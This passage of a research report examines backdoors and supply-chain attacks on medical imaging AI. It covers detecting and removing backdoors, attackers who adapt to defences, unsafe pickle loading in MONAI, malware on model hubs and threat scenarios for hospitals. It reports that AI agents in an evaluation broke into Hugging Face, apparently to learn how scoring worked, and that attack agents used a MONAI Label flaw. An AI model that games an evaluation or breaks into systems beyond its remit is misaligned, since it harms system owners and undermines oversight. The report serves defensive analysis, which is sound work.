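Some false alarms come from real weaknesses in the model. TrojAI's researchers found that clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. Medical images contain many features that could become such shortcuts. Nikulins and colleagues used pen marks around a skin lesion as a deliberate trigger, but the marks could also become an accidental one if dermatologists mark suspicious lesions more often. A security team would count that alarm as false, but a hospital should still want to know about it because the model would misdiagnose marked lesions even though nobody had tampered with it.

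The scores are also a poor guide to how the detectors would perform on other collections of models. Detectors tended to fit the details of each round, and many were very sensitive to their settings. NIST warns on the competition's website that results apply only to the dataset tested and don't measure a detector's general quality. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the benefit on held-out data varied. A company that wanted to scan a downloaded encoder would be wise to run more than one kind of test, and to try them first on medical models it had backdoored itself.

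Encoders add a further difficulty because they don't output diagnoses that could serve as class t. The company would have to add a classifier first, or search for a small pattern that moves the embeddings of many different X-rays towards a single point. The image rounds with published reconstruction results used finished classifiers and object detectors, so they don't show how well a backdoor detector would work on an encoder like UNI or BiomedCLIP.

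### Removing a backdoor with a few clean images

A developer can also skip detection and treat every outside model as suspect. Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. Fine-pruning then trains the remaining network on clean images, which repairs some of the damage from pruning and may further weaken the backdoor.

Other methods change more of the network. Selective amnesia, developed by one TrojAI team, trains the model on images with random labels until it forgets both its real task and the backdoor, then reteaches the real task with a small set of correct labels. Another TrojAI method, ETF-FT, replaces the final layer with a fixed random one and fine-tunes everything before it. This should work against the backdoors of Choudhary, Eggen and their colleagues, which depend on altered weights near the output, though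 Reese and colleagues don't describe a test against them.

TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity. For a backdoored model,

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept)

For a clean model, only the second part counts. In a 2024 round on image classifiers, the research institute SRI compared simple pruning with two versions of its own method. In both versions, a second network compares the model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 clean reference images. One version rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the activity so the model can still classify them.

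| Method | Attack success left | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in a table. The other figures in that row work out to about 0.94 if half the models were clean, so 0.97 is probably a slip.

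Pruning left models without backdoors only 51% accurate (see the pruning row), so "cleaning" every download as a precaution is risky. This was a simple form of pruning, and better versions exist, but the result shows that removal can do more harm than the backdoor itself, particularly if backdoors are rare.

SRI's correction method did much better, but it needed material that no hospital has. The second network learned from 288 street-sign classifiers, 144 of them backdoored. Nobody has published a comparable collection of tampered chest X-ray models, and building one would take a separate research project. In a separate test, correction worked better with reference images from the right domain, leaving attack success at 17.8%, compared with 29.0% with images from elsewhere.

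Most removal methods also need clean labelled images. Reese and colleagues describe one that works with 5% of the original training data. For the chest X-ray system with 341,355 annotated cases, that would be about 17,000 cases, and a small hospital is unlikely to have that many X-rays with reliable labels. It also can't use the vendor's images if it distrusts the vendor's data. *Clean & Compact* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by repairing a network without any data, based on how the structure of its weights responds to triggers. This still requires the weights, which a hospital that buys a finished product rarely gets.

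A repaired model may still contain a backdoor even if the attack success rate is low. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since traces can remain after the main effect disappears. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) compares ordinary repairs with an ideal one, in which the defender knows the exact trigger and trains the model on triggered images with correct labels. Real defenders could do this only if they had already caught one of the attacker's images.

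There is little medical evidence on repairing backdoored models. DePLe, the method for replacing a suspect prompt, often left the attack success rate too high for a hospital to rely on the method. Pruning and fine-tuning worked reasonably well against an ECG backdoor that its maker hadn't designed to resist them. Yang and colleagues presented an attack on raw CT measurements at MICCAI 2024, a medical imaging conference. Their published experiments measured attack success and image quality but tested no defence.

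### Testing the images sent to a finished product

A hospital without the data or weights can still check each scan on its way in. STRIP, an early method of this kind, overlays the scan with other images and sends the blends to the model. An ordinary scan should produce varied answers, because each overlay hides or adds something. If the scan carries a strong trigger, the model may keep giving the attacker's answer whatever lies on top. The tester measures variety with entropy:

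H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. If the model is split 50:50 on a blend, H is 1 bit. If it is 99% sure, H is about 0.08. A scan whose blends have a consistently low H is suspicious.

Chest X-rays probably make detection by blending harder. A blend of two normal chest X-rays still looks roughly like a normal chest X-ray, so a healthy patient's scan could get the same confident answer every time and be wrongly flagged. Blending may also dilute a faint trigger until it stops working, in which case the test would miss it. The hospital also needs the model's probabilities, but a product may return only a finding.

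Even a low false alarm rate would create a lot of work. If a hospital takes 50,000 X-rays a year and 1% of ordinary scans raise an alarm, someone has to investigate 500 alarms a year, all of them false if nobody is attacking the hospital. Staff would soon learn to ignore them. A sensible alternative might be to send the flagged scans to a radiologist without the AI result, which takes some reading time but doesn't require anyone to decide whether an attack took place.

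Software can also try to clean every scan instead of rejecting suspicious ones. One TrojAI team blurred images to remove triggers made of fine detail. This wouldn't stop the frequency trigger of Feng and colleagues, which alters only the lowest frequencies in an image, because blurring leaves those largely intact. Blurring could also soften the thin line at the edge of a small pneumothorax, which the radiologist needs to see.

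*SampDetox* (2024) cleans images in a more elaborate way that needs neither the model's weights nor any training data. It adds noise to the image, with much stronger noise in areas that seem to contain a visible trigger, and then restores the picture with a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise). This makes sense for photographs, where the subject matters more than the texture, but the generated detail is a serious drawback in medicine. The diffusion model could replace a small nodule with healthy-looking lung, and even an accurate diagnostic model would then miss it. Before using such a method, a hospital would have to measure how many real findings it erases.

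Guan, Liang and He (2024), in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, detect poisoned images among those arriving during normal use, then use them to remove the backdoor from the model. This overcomes the shortage of triggered examples. But the repair changes the model's weights, so a hospital would need the vendor's cooperation. Repair also can't begin until the attacker has started sending triggered images, and by then some patients may already have received a wrong result.

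### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attackers who did nothing to avoid the defence, which is a generous assumption. Tamang has publicly released the clustering and spectral software, and code for other detectors is also public. An attacker can therefore run the same tests as the buyer and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

In the clearest medical example, pruning and fine-tuning barely weakened an ECG backdoor that Wang, Nepal and colleagues had built to withstand them. A developer who had tested these methods only on a version of the backdoor without that resistance would have thought them fairly effective.

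Clustering has a similar weakness. It relies on triggered images having unusual embeddings for their class, but the attacks on pretrained encoders are designed to give triggered images nearly the same embedding as ordinary ones. If a poisoner achieved this through the training data alone, clustering would find no separate group. That is harder than altering the weights directly, and the X-ray experiment doesn't show whether it's feasible.

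TrojAI used only limited numbers of advanced attacks, and Reese and colleagues list adaptive triggers and cryptographic backdoors as future work. Proofs show that cryptographic backdoors can't be detected efficiently under certain assumptions, so better detectors wouldn't help against them.

An attacker may be able to evade detection simply by using a trigger that works less often. In a TrojAI round on language models, four detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the researchers then tested them on a set of 12 models in which the backdoored ones had less reliable triggers, performance varied, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. A test on 12 language models is weak evidence about X-ray classifiers. Still, researchers usually judge a backdoor by how close its success rate comes to 100%, while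 someone who wanted a hospital to miss diagnoses could do plenty of damage with one that worked half the time.

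## What audits and incidents show about model files and the software that loads them

Some checkpoint formats allow a model file to run an attacker's code on the victim's computer when it is opened, so the attacker doesn't need a backdoor. The evidence comes more from security advisories for software that medical imaging teams use, scans of model hubs and real break-ins than from laboratory studies.

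### How opening a model file can run code

Python, the programming language behind most medical imaging AI, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to a file. A pickle file holds the objects' contents and instructions for rebuilding them, which Python runs when it opens the file. Some of these instructions call functions. Legitimate files need this because a complicated object often has to be built by a function. But the instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including ones that start other programs. In *Remove Pickle usage to improve security of Monai*, the GitHub user coldwaterq described pickle as "effectively fully functional python code".

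PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers use to build neural networks, has traditionally stored checkpoints as pickles. A malicious checkpoint can therefore run code before the model processes any images. The file can also contain a good model, so the developer's accuracy tests would look normal.

The code runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-58756* points out that medical imaging software often has access to patient data, expensive processors and a hospital's internal network. It may also have access to training labels and other models. An intruder could plant a backdoor in a model from a different source by relabeling X-rays or replacing the finished model's weights.

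Weights-only loading is one of developers' two main protections. It still reads a pickle but rejects any instruction outside a short list of harmless ones, such as those that rebuild arrays of numbers. PyTorch made this the default in version 2.6, in January 2025, though a program can switch it off. The restricted loader can also have bugs. In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even in weights-only mode.

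The safetensors format contains no instructions for the loader to run. The file begins with a list of each array's name, shape, number type and position, and the rest is raw numbers for the loader to copy. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

Neither protection makes the weights trustworthy. A backdoored encoder keeps its backdoor when saved as safetensors. The format also doesn't protect against other code in the repository. For instance, the code in chuhac's BiomedCLIP repository would run regardless of the weights' format.

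### MONAI's repairs from September 2025 to June 2026

Developers of the medical imaging toolkit MONAI have spent more than a year removing unsafe loading from its code. The first public step was three advisories in September 2025.

MONAI used weights-only loading in part of the code that handles its model bundles, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), other parts of the toolkit still loaded checkpoints without that restriction. A developer who downloaded a malicious pretrained model from Hugging Face could run an attacker's code just by loading the model. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

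Another advisory concerned data files. NVD's *CVE-2025-58757 Detail* (2025) describes a function that automatically unpickled dataset entries whose names had a certain ending, without any safety check. OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) also gives this flaw a severity score of 8.8. The remaining advisory, about unpacking archive files, had the same score.

The two scores are identical but rest on different assumptions. The checkpoint flaw is scored for an attacker who already has basic access to the system and needs no help from a user. The data flaw is scored for an outsider who needs a user to do something, such as open a file. This second scenario also seems to fit a malicious checkpoint on a public hub better than the first does. Neither score measures how likely an attack is. vuln.today's *Monai CVE-2025-58757* (2025) puts the probability of exploitation for the data flaw at only 0.6%.

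MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.1* lists fixes for all three. Anyone who relied on the NVD entry could have missed this, because its description still reflects the situation at publication, when no fix existed. The vuln.today page lists 1.5.1 as the fixed version but also carries machine-written advice that no patch is available.

The next flaw became public in January 2026 and affected how MONAI downloads private bundles from NVIDIA's online catalogue. The bundles arrive as zip archives, and a malicious file name in an archive can make the unpacking program write the file to a different folder, where it may overwrite something important. MONAI already had a function that blocks such names, and its similar download functions used it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), the function for private bundles did not, apparently through an oversight.

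OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1678* (2026) rates this flaw 5.3. An attack would be difficult, need a user's involvement and not directly expose data, but it could alter files, which matters more for tampering than the middling score suggests. MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.2* lists one security fix, for this flaw.

### The fix that was missing

GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026), dated April 7, describes another unsafe use of pickle, this time in Auto3DSeg, the part of MONAI that automates the training of 3D segmentation models. According to the advisory, a function for reopening saved Auto3DSeg work unpickled any file it received, and version 1.5.2 contains the fix.

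Version 1.5.2 did not contain that fix. According to Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, which reproduces a follow-up advisory, nobody had changed the relevant file since July 2024, about 18 months before MONAI released 1.5.2 on January 29, 2026. The function still unpickled data in three places. It checked that the loaded object had the right structure only after loading it, when any malicious code would already have run. The person who reported the problem confirmed it by running the code from 1.5.2.

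The April advisory seems to have confused two repairs. SecureLayer7's *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)* found that it had cited the zip-archive repair as the pickle repair. MONAI's notes for version 1.5.2 support this, since they mention only the bundle flaw. Snyk's vulnerability database entry, *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting monai package* (2026), was published almost immediately, on April 8, and correctly listed no fixed version.

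MONAI (2026) did not fix the vulnerability until version 1.6.0, published on June 11. A company that followed the April advisory and installed 1.5.2 would have remained exposed for another nine weeks while believing it was safe. An automated scanner that compared version numbers with the advisory would also have reported 1.5.2 as safe.

MONAI's *What's new in 1.6.0* describes a more thorough change than the earlier repairs. Auto3DSeg now saves its work as JSON, a plain text format that holds data but no instructions. The old pickle functions are off by default, and according to SecureLayer7, they raise an error unless the user sets a particular option. Even then they display a warning.

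Version 1.6.0 also fixed a vulnerability in how MONAI loads image data. MONAI can read images stored in the file format of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. These files may contain pickles, which earlier versions always accepted. According to SecureLayer7's *MONAI NumpyReader Unsafe Deserialization via allow_pickle=True*, previous fixes had missed the reader for these files. An attacker could have supplied a crafted "scan" instead of a model, so a company that trained all its models from random weights would still have been at risk if it accepted such files from outside.

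| Advisory | What could trigger the flaw | Severity | Announced fix | Actual fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Loading a checkpoint | 8.8 | 1.5.1 | 1.5.1 |
| September 2025 | Loading certain dataset entries | 8.8 | 1.5.1 | 1.5.1 |
| January 2026 | Downloading a private bundle | 5.3 | 1.5.2 | 1.5.2 |
| April 2026, with a later correction | Reopening saved Auto3DSeg work | 7.8 | 1.5.2 | 1.6.0 |
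| 2026 | Reading a NumPy image file | 7.8 | 1.6.0 | 1.6.0 |

Upgrading to 1.6.0 may not remove every known flaw. The aggregator vuln.today lists nine more MONAI entries from September and October 2026, at least five of which affect 1.6.0. In one, a malicious bundle runs code when MONAI loads it. In another, an attacker who controls part of the network connection tampers with pretrained weights for the SENet neural network as they download. The entries are short summaries, so they deserve less confidence than the advisories that MONAI's release notes confirm. Some may also overlap with flaws already in the table.

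Coldwaterq suggested removing pickle from every MONAI project, arguing that developers often assume nobody can alter a pickle once they have saved it. Later events support that approach. MONAI's maintainers knew how to load files safely and did so in several places, but each unsafe function they overlooked gave attackers another way in.

In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) disclosed a similar checkpoint-loading flaw in PyTorch Image Models, a popular library of image networks. MahmoodLab's instructions for UNI use this library, so the flaw could affect a pathology team that has never installed MONAI. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.26.

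### What scans of model hubs have found

A flaw in a loader is dangerous only if someone supplies a malicious file. Several groups have tried to measure how common such files are.

Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Weights-only loading could not open 15% of the pickle models, or about 7% of all popular models, because their files depended on instructions outside the permitted list. A developer who wants to use one of these models has to convert the file, allow extra instructions or, most easily, turn the protection off.

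Using pickle is not a sign of bad intent. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 705,000 models for files that did something malicious and found 91, or about 1 in 7,700. Some of these stole browser passwords, collected information about the computer or gave an outsider remote control of it. The researchers also found nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets.

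Protect AI, a security company that scans files for Hugging Face, reported that by April 2025 it had examined 1.41 million repositories and flagged "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is roughly 3.7% of the number of repositories, almost 300 times the rate in *Models Are Codes*. The two figures measure different things, because Protect AI's total includes files that could behave dangerously or merely look unusual. It would be a mistake to describe all 51,700 as malware.

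The smaller figure may instead be too low, because researchers can count only the malicious files they recognise. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that carried malicious code without triggering the hub's scanner. They escaped detection partly because their pickle files were broken. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached the damaged part and stopped, but the scanner did not handle damaged files properly. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a demonstration than an active attack.

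In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, a systematic study of this weakness, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) identified 22 ways in which five common AI toolkits load pickles and found that existing scanners overlooked 19 of them entirely. They also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse inside a pickle, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. The share of malicious files on Hugging Face that scanners miss may be lower, because the researchers were looking for gaps, while an ordinary criminal may reuse a trick that scanners already know. A determined attacker could still find the same gaps.

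A scanner works from either a list of forbidden functions, which an attacker can avoid, or a list of permitted ones, which will reject some benign models. *PickleBall* tries to reduce this trade-off by identifying which functions each machine-learning library needs. It loaded 79.8% of the benign pickle models in the researchers' tests and rejected every malicious one. A hospital could accept that rate, since it needs only a few models and can ask for another format when one fails to load, but a hub that serves millions of people would find it harder to block a fifth of benign files.

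None of these studies reports a separate rate for medical models. A developer who downloads BiomedCLIP from Microsoft's page probably faces a lower risk than one who picks a model at random, provided the page is genuine and Microsoft's account is secure. More importantly, all these scans look for code, so they would not detect a backdoor that exists only in a checkpoint's numerical weights.

### When the source itself is compromised

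Careful developers tend to download from official sources, which helps only if attackers have not compromised those sources. In 2017, BadNets surveyed model downloads and found some without hashes and one whose hash did not match. Since then, attackers have taken over packages that developers had good reason to trust.

In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. PyTorch's test releases relied on a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but the usual installer gave the public copy priority. For about five days, people who installed a test release on Linux received the malicious package, which collected files and system information and sent them to the attacker. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

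In December 2024, an attacker added cryptocurrency-mining code to software releases from Ultralytics, which makes YOLO, a family of object-detection models that medical researchers also use to locate lesions and other findings. According to PyPI's analysis, the attacker exploited the project's automated build process on GitHub, so the first malicious releases came through the official publishing route. File signing would have offered limited help, because the build process that produced those releases would also have signed them.

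Cryptocurrency mining is easy to notice because it keeps the processor busy. Someone with the same access could instead have changed a few lines of the code that prepares images or chooses training labels, without slowing the computers. Neither of these attackers tried to alter a model, but the access they gained makes Gao and colleagues' warning about poisoned libraries look realistic.

Credentials for model hubs have been stolen or exposed. In late 2023 the security company Lasso found 1,681 valid Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords for software, in public code. Of these, 655 allowed the holder to change repositories as well as read them, and some gave access to the accounts of large organisations such as Meta. An attacker with such a token could replace a model's weights under the owner's name, and a developer who checked only the name would not notice. Lasso reported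 the tokens and did not find that anyone had used them this way.

The most prominent hub break-in came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The evaluator METR concluded in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. That motive gives no particular reason to suspect that medical models were altered, but studying what the agents did and why is different from verifying millions of hosted files. A developer with a copy of a model from before July can check it against the current version in a few seconds by comparing their hashes.

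### An attack through medical imaging software

The incident closest to medical AI began in September 2026 and involved MONAI Label, a program separate from the main MONAI toolkit. Clinicians and researchers use MONAI Label to outline organs and lesions on scans. A model suggests outlines and learns from their corrections.

On September 10, Amazon's security researchers found a publicly accessible server running Cairn, an open-source tool that directs AI agents to break into computers. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the server still held its operator's instructions, in Simplified Chinese, and a history of the agents' actions. The operator had given Cairn the addresses of university computers in East Asia and told it to gain access, and the agents chose the steps themselves.

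Most of the agents' attempts failed, including one that took 148 actions over 16 hours and another in which they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. They succeeded against a medical imaging application that let anyone upload a file and choose where it was saved. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, explains that the agents went from exploring the application to writing files wherever they liked in about 11 minutes. They gained full control of the machine in a later session, after placing a program on the server and using the application's training function to start it. Some headlines incorrectly reported that they had taken over the machine within the 11 minutes.

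Amazon was highly confident that nobody had reported the flaw before. Amazon did not name the application, but MONAI Label's maintainers did. The flaw scored 9.8 and affects every version up to 0.8.5, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, and that the government told federal agencies to patch it.

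Secondary sources again leave it unclear which version fixes the vulnerability. Intruder's machine-written overview gives 0.8.6, whereas *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (Jack, 2026) advises upgrading to 0.8.8. After the Auto3DSeg episode, administrators would be wise to install the newest release and check that its code contains the fix.

The published accounts do not describe any altered scan, label or model. The operator seems to have wanted access to university computers in general, and the imaging software happened to provide it. But such a server holds images and annotations and can train models, so someone with full control of it could change both the labels and the weights. That is almost everything an attacker needs for the data-poisoning attacks researchers have tested on X-rays and tissue slides.

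Amazon found the attack because the attackers had left their own server open to the public. The flaw might still be unknown if they had set a password.

### No publicly documented clinical case

There appears to be no public report of anyone altering the weights or training data of a medical imaging model in clinical use to make it produce wrong results. The known incidents involve stolen data, hijacked computers and vulnerable software. Researchers planted the known medical backdoors in their own models.

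How reassuring that is depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed. Suppose k products contain a backdoor, and each has a probability d that someone finds it and makes it public. If the cases are independent, the probability of hearing nothing is

(1 − d)^k

If ten products had been tampered with and each had a 50% chance of being discovered, the probability of discovering none would be about 0.1%, so a lack of reported cases would be strong evidence against tampering on that scale. With a 1% chance of discovery for each, the probability would be about 90%, and a lack of reported cases would be very weak evidence.

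For crude tampering, d may be fairly high. If a model suddenly missed large tumours in many patients, users would complain and the vendor would have to investigate. The lack of such reports is decent evidence that nobody has caused widespread, obvious failures through tampering. For a well-made backdoor, d is probably close to the lower figure, because its mistakes look like ordinary errors. A radiologist who caught one would correct the report and move on. Even a vendor that investigated would probably first suspect poor image quality or an unusual patient.

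The lack of reported backdoors would be stronger evidence of their absence if investigators had searched systematically. Suppose they could test all 1,094 FDA-authorised radiology devices with a detector that catches 67% of backdoored models, about as good as TrojAI's best. If three devices had backdoors, the detector would have a 0.33³, or about 4%, chance of missing all three. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that fewer than three of the devices had a backdoor of the kind the detector can find.

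If the search raised false alarms on 5% of clean devices, investigators would have about 55 to resolve. They would also need the manufacturers' weights, and the 67% figure may be optimistic for medical models. Nobody has published even a small version of this search, such as a test of 50 cleared products. Until someone does, the number of backdoors found in commercial imaging software will stay at zero, whether or not any exist.

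## Who would tamper, how, and how many hospitals it could reach

Nobody has documented a case of tampering in clinical use, so the likely attackers and the spread of the damage can only be estimated. Security specialists do this through threat analysis, in which they imagine an attacker with a given kind of access and work out what could follow. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies to build eight hypothetical scenarios for medical AI.

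Of eight projected attack scenarios, the one with the widest reach starts at a vendor. An attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples to the training data of a foundation model such as MedCLIP or BiomedCLIP. The backdoor survives when hospitals fine-tune the model for their own use, and 50 to 200 institutions rely on the model for more than a year before anyone notices. Abtahi and colleagues describe all eight scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". They give this one medium confidence, meaning its support comes from similar studies in related fields, and they give none of the eight a high rating.

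### Where the 200 hospitals and the year come from

The vendor scenario rests on a 2024 preprint by Guo and colleagues and on the SolarWinds attack. The preprint is about backdoors in networks that learn one task after another, so it is relevant to whether a backdoor can survive later training. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders slipped malicious code into a software company's product and so reached thousands of organisations, which shows that a trusted supplier can unknowingly deliver an attack. Neither provides a number of hospitals, and Abtahi and colleagues show no calculation for the range of 50 to 200.

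The range is a reasonable guess at how many hospitals might share one model, and perhaps low, since more than 10,000 institutions can already access Mayo Clinic's apps through one marketplace. But in the scenario, each institution fine-tunes its own copy, so the backdoor would have to survive up to 200 separate rounds of training. A commercial manufacturer would more likely fine-tune the model once and send every customer the same weights, so the backdoor would reach either all of that manufacturer's hospitals or none.

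The scenario also relies on poisoning the pretraining data, which is an inefficient method. In experiments on everyday images, it worked much less reliably than altering the finished weights, which a dishonest employee at the vendor might well be able to do.

The detection time is also an estimate, and it varies within the paper. The abstract gives 6 to 12 months as common, a later passage gives 6 to 24, and the conclusion gives 12 to 24 or more. One summary lists the delay among the empirical findings, but the overview introducing the scenarios attributes it to expert judgement. Nobody could have measured it, because nobody has publicly reported catching a backdoor in a deployed medical model. It is fair to expect slow detection, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as specific as "over a year".

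Abtahi and colleagues prioritized studies that reported reproducible attacks. This makes sense for showing what is possible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an attack would work, because failed attacks were less likely to be among the 41 studies.

### Whether a few hundred poisoned images are enough

The paper claims that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a model, however large the dataset. If so, a company training on a million X-rays would be no safer than one training on 10,000.

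The evidence on dataset size comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns such a model into a product.

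For radiology and pathology networks, Abtahi and colleagues give a range of 100 to 500 poisoned images and cite the journal version of BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues attacked networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs. Abtahi and colleagues also cite BadNets for the claim that networks trained on 10,000 images and on a million need about the same number of poisoned ones, but neither of the image collections in BadNets comes near a million. For their vision transformer figures, they cite a paper from 2018, two years before researchers introduced vision transformers. The table with these figures also lists ten references in an appendix, which may offer better support.

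Other experiments on images had mixed results. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned image-text models that learn from captioned web photographs, much as BiomedCLIP learns from captioned figures. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, retested published attacks under the same conditions, limiting the attacker to faint changes that left the labels correct. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) used an ordinary patch but chose carefully which pictures to poison. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tried to target every class with one attack.

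| Study | Training data | Poisoned samples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 6 to 260 billion units of text | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million captioned photographs | 300 | About 50% |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack* | 50,000 small pictures | 50 to 500 | 92% to 98% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 50,000 small pictures | 500 | 1% and 3% for two backdoor attacks |
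| *Universal Backdoor Attacks* | Photographs in 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes | 12,000 | 99.7%, 91.8% and 47.3% |

A few hundred poisoned images can be enough in a small dataset if the attacker can change labels. The last row can't show whether larger datasets are harder to poison, because the number of classes grew along with the dataset, leaving the attacker with six poisoned images per class, then three, then two. The best evidence that size gives little protection comes from Carlini and Terzis, who found that a dataset five times as large was not much harder to poison in a related attack, which made the model misread one particular photograph.

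Abtahi and colleagues cite a study by Schwarzschild and colleagues as support, but it supports them only partly. Schwarzschild and colleagues did find that the percentage of poisoned data is a bad way to compare attacks. However, when they kept the percentage at 1% and enlarged the dataset, attack success followed no consistent trend. If the absolute number of poisoned images were what mattered, success should have risen, because the larger datasets contained more of them.

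None of these experiments used medical scans. Someone could answer much of the question by stamping the same 250 images and training on 10,000 public chest X-rays, then on 100,000.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second health-sector analysis, also warns that about 100 poisoned examples can be enough. It cites the same language-model experiment that Abtahi and colleagues use for several of their figures, so it doesn't add independent evidence. Goh and colleagues do, however, confine their argument to language models.

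### Who would want to do it

Abtahi and colleagues suggest possible culprits including insurers that want to pay fewer claims, drug companies, rival health systems, groups hostile to certain patients, and governments that want a weakness they could exploit in a future crisis. In most of their scenarios, the attacker is an insider, such as a radiology technician or data analyst, who adds bad data during normal work.

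Money is the weakest of these motives for most outsiders, because ransomware is an easier way to make it. A criminal who locks a hospital's image archive can demand payment that day, while someone who plants a backdoor has to wait for the manufacturer to finish the model, get it cleared and bring it to market, and even then has nothing to sell. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that attacks on healthcare have reached unprecedented levels and that radiology departments are particularly vulnerable.

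Extortion could change that. An attacker might tell a manufacturer that its product contains a backdoor and demand money to keep quiet. The manufacturer couldn't easily prove the claim false, so the threat might work even if there were no backdoor. But a sensible manufacturer would ask for a demonstration, which would give it an image containing the trigger, something defenders usually lack.

Fraud is more plausible where software helps to decide a payment. A clinic controls the scans it submits, so it could add a trigger that makes the model report a condition the patient doesn't have, then bill for treating it. A claimant who submits a scan to an insurer could use a trigger in the same way. Either would still need someone who had tampered with the model, but that person could sell the trigger to many customers, as could the contractor that trained a bank's loan classifier in Goldwasser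 and colleagues' example.

Some of the proposed schemes look impractical. In one, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit doctors with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, so that false records enter the training data for later models. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. That is cheap, but the scheme would be hard to keep secret. If each of 200 accomplices had a 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99^200, or about 13%.

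Sabotage fits the evidence best because a saboteur doesn't need to be paid and can tolerate a long delay. It also requires the fewest people, since one resentful employee with access to the weights would be enough.

A saboteur who wants missed diagnoses usually has to fool a radiologist as well as the software. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 10% of small pneumothoraces, and good software cuts that to 5%. A backdoor that stops the software from flagging them would return the miss rate to 10%, or higher if the radiologists have come to trust a negative result. So most patients whose scans contain the trigger would still get the right diagnosis. Radiologists provide much less protection where the software decides which scans they read first, or whether anyone reads them at all.

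### Getting a trigger into the hospital

Tampering with a model used in 200 hospitals has no effect until the model receives a trigger. If the trigger is a pattern that software adds to the image, the attacker needs access to the scanner, the network or the image archive when the patient is scanned.

Recent security notices suggest that attackers could gain such access. IntelePACS is a widely used PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the software in which hospitals store and view scans. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a flaw that lets attackers hijack an administrator's session, change or delete study data, and lock out legitimate users. The FDA classified the recall as Class 2, the middle of its three levels. The manufacturer, Intelerad, told hospitals to restrict access while it worked on patches.

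GE HealthCare had similar problems with its Centricity image viewers. In a 2025 recall notice, the FDA warned that a malicious person could identify the service login and potentially manipulate patient data. In a 2026 notice, it described user credentials that may be exposed on the workstation. Orthanc, an open-source image server, had a flaw that attackers could exploit over the internet. A researcher told SecurityWeek that he had seen 615 exposed servers, and that an intruder could manipulate patient data and delete X-rays.

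These notices describe weaknesses rather than attacks, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks exploiting the Orthanc flaw. In some cases, "data" could also mean names and reports, and changing those wouldn't add a trigger to an image.

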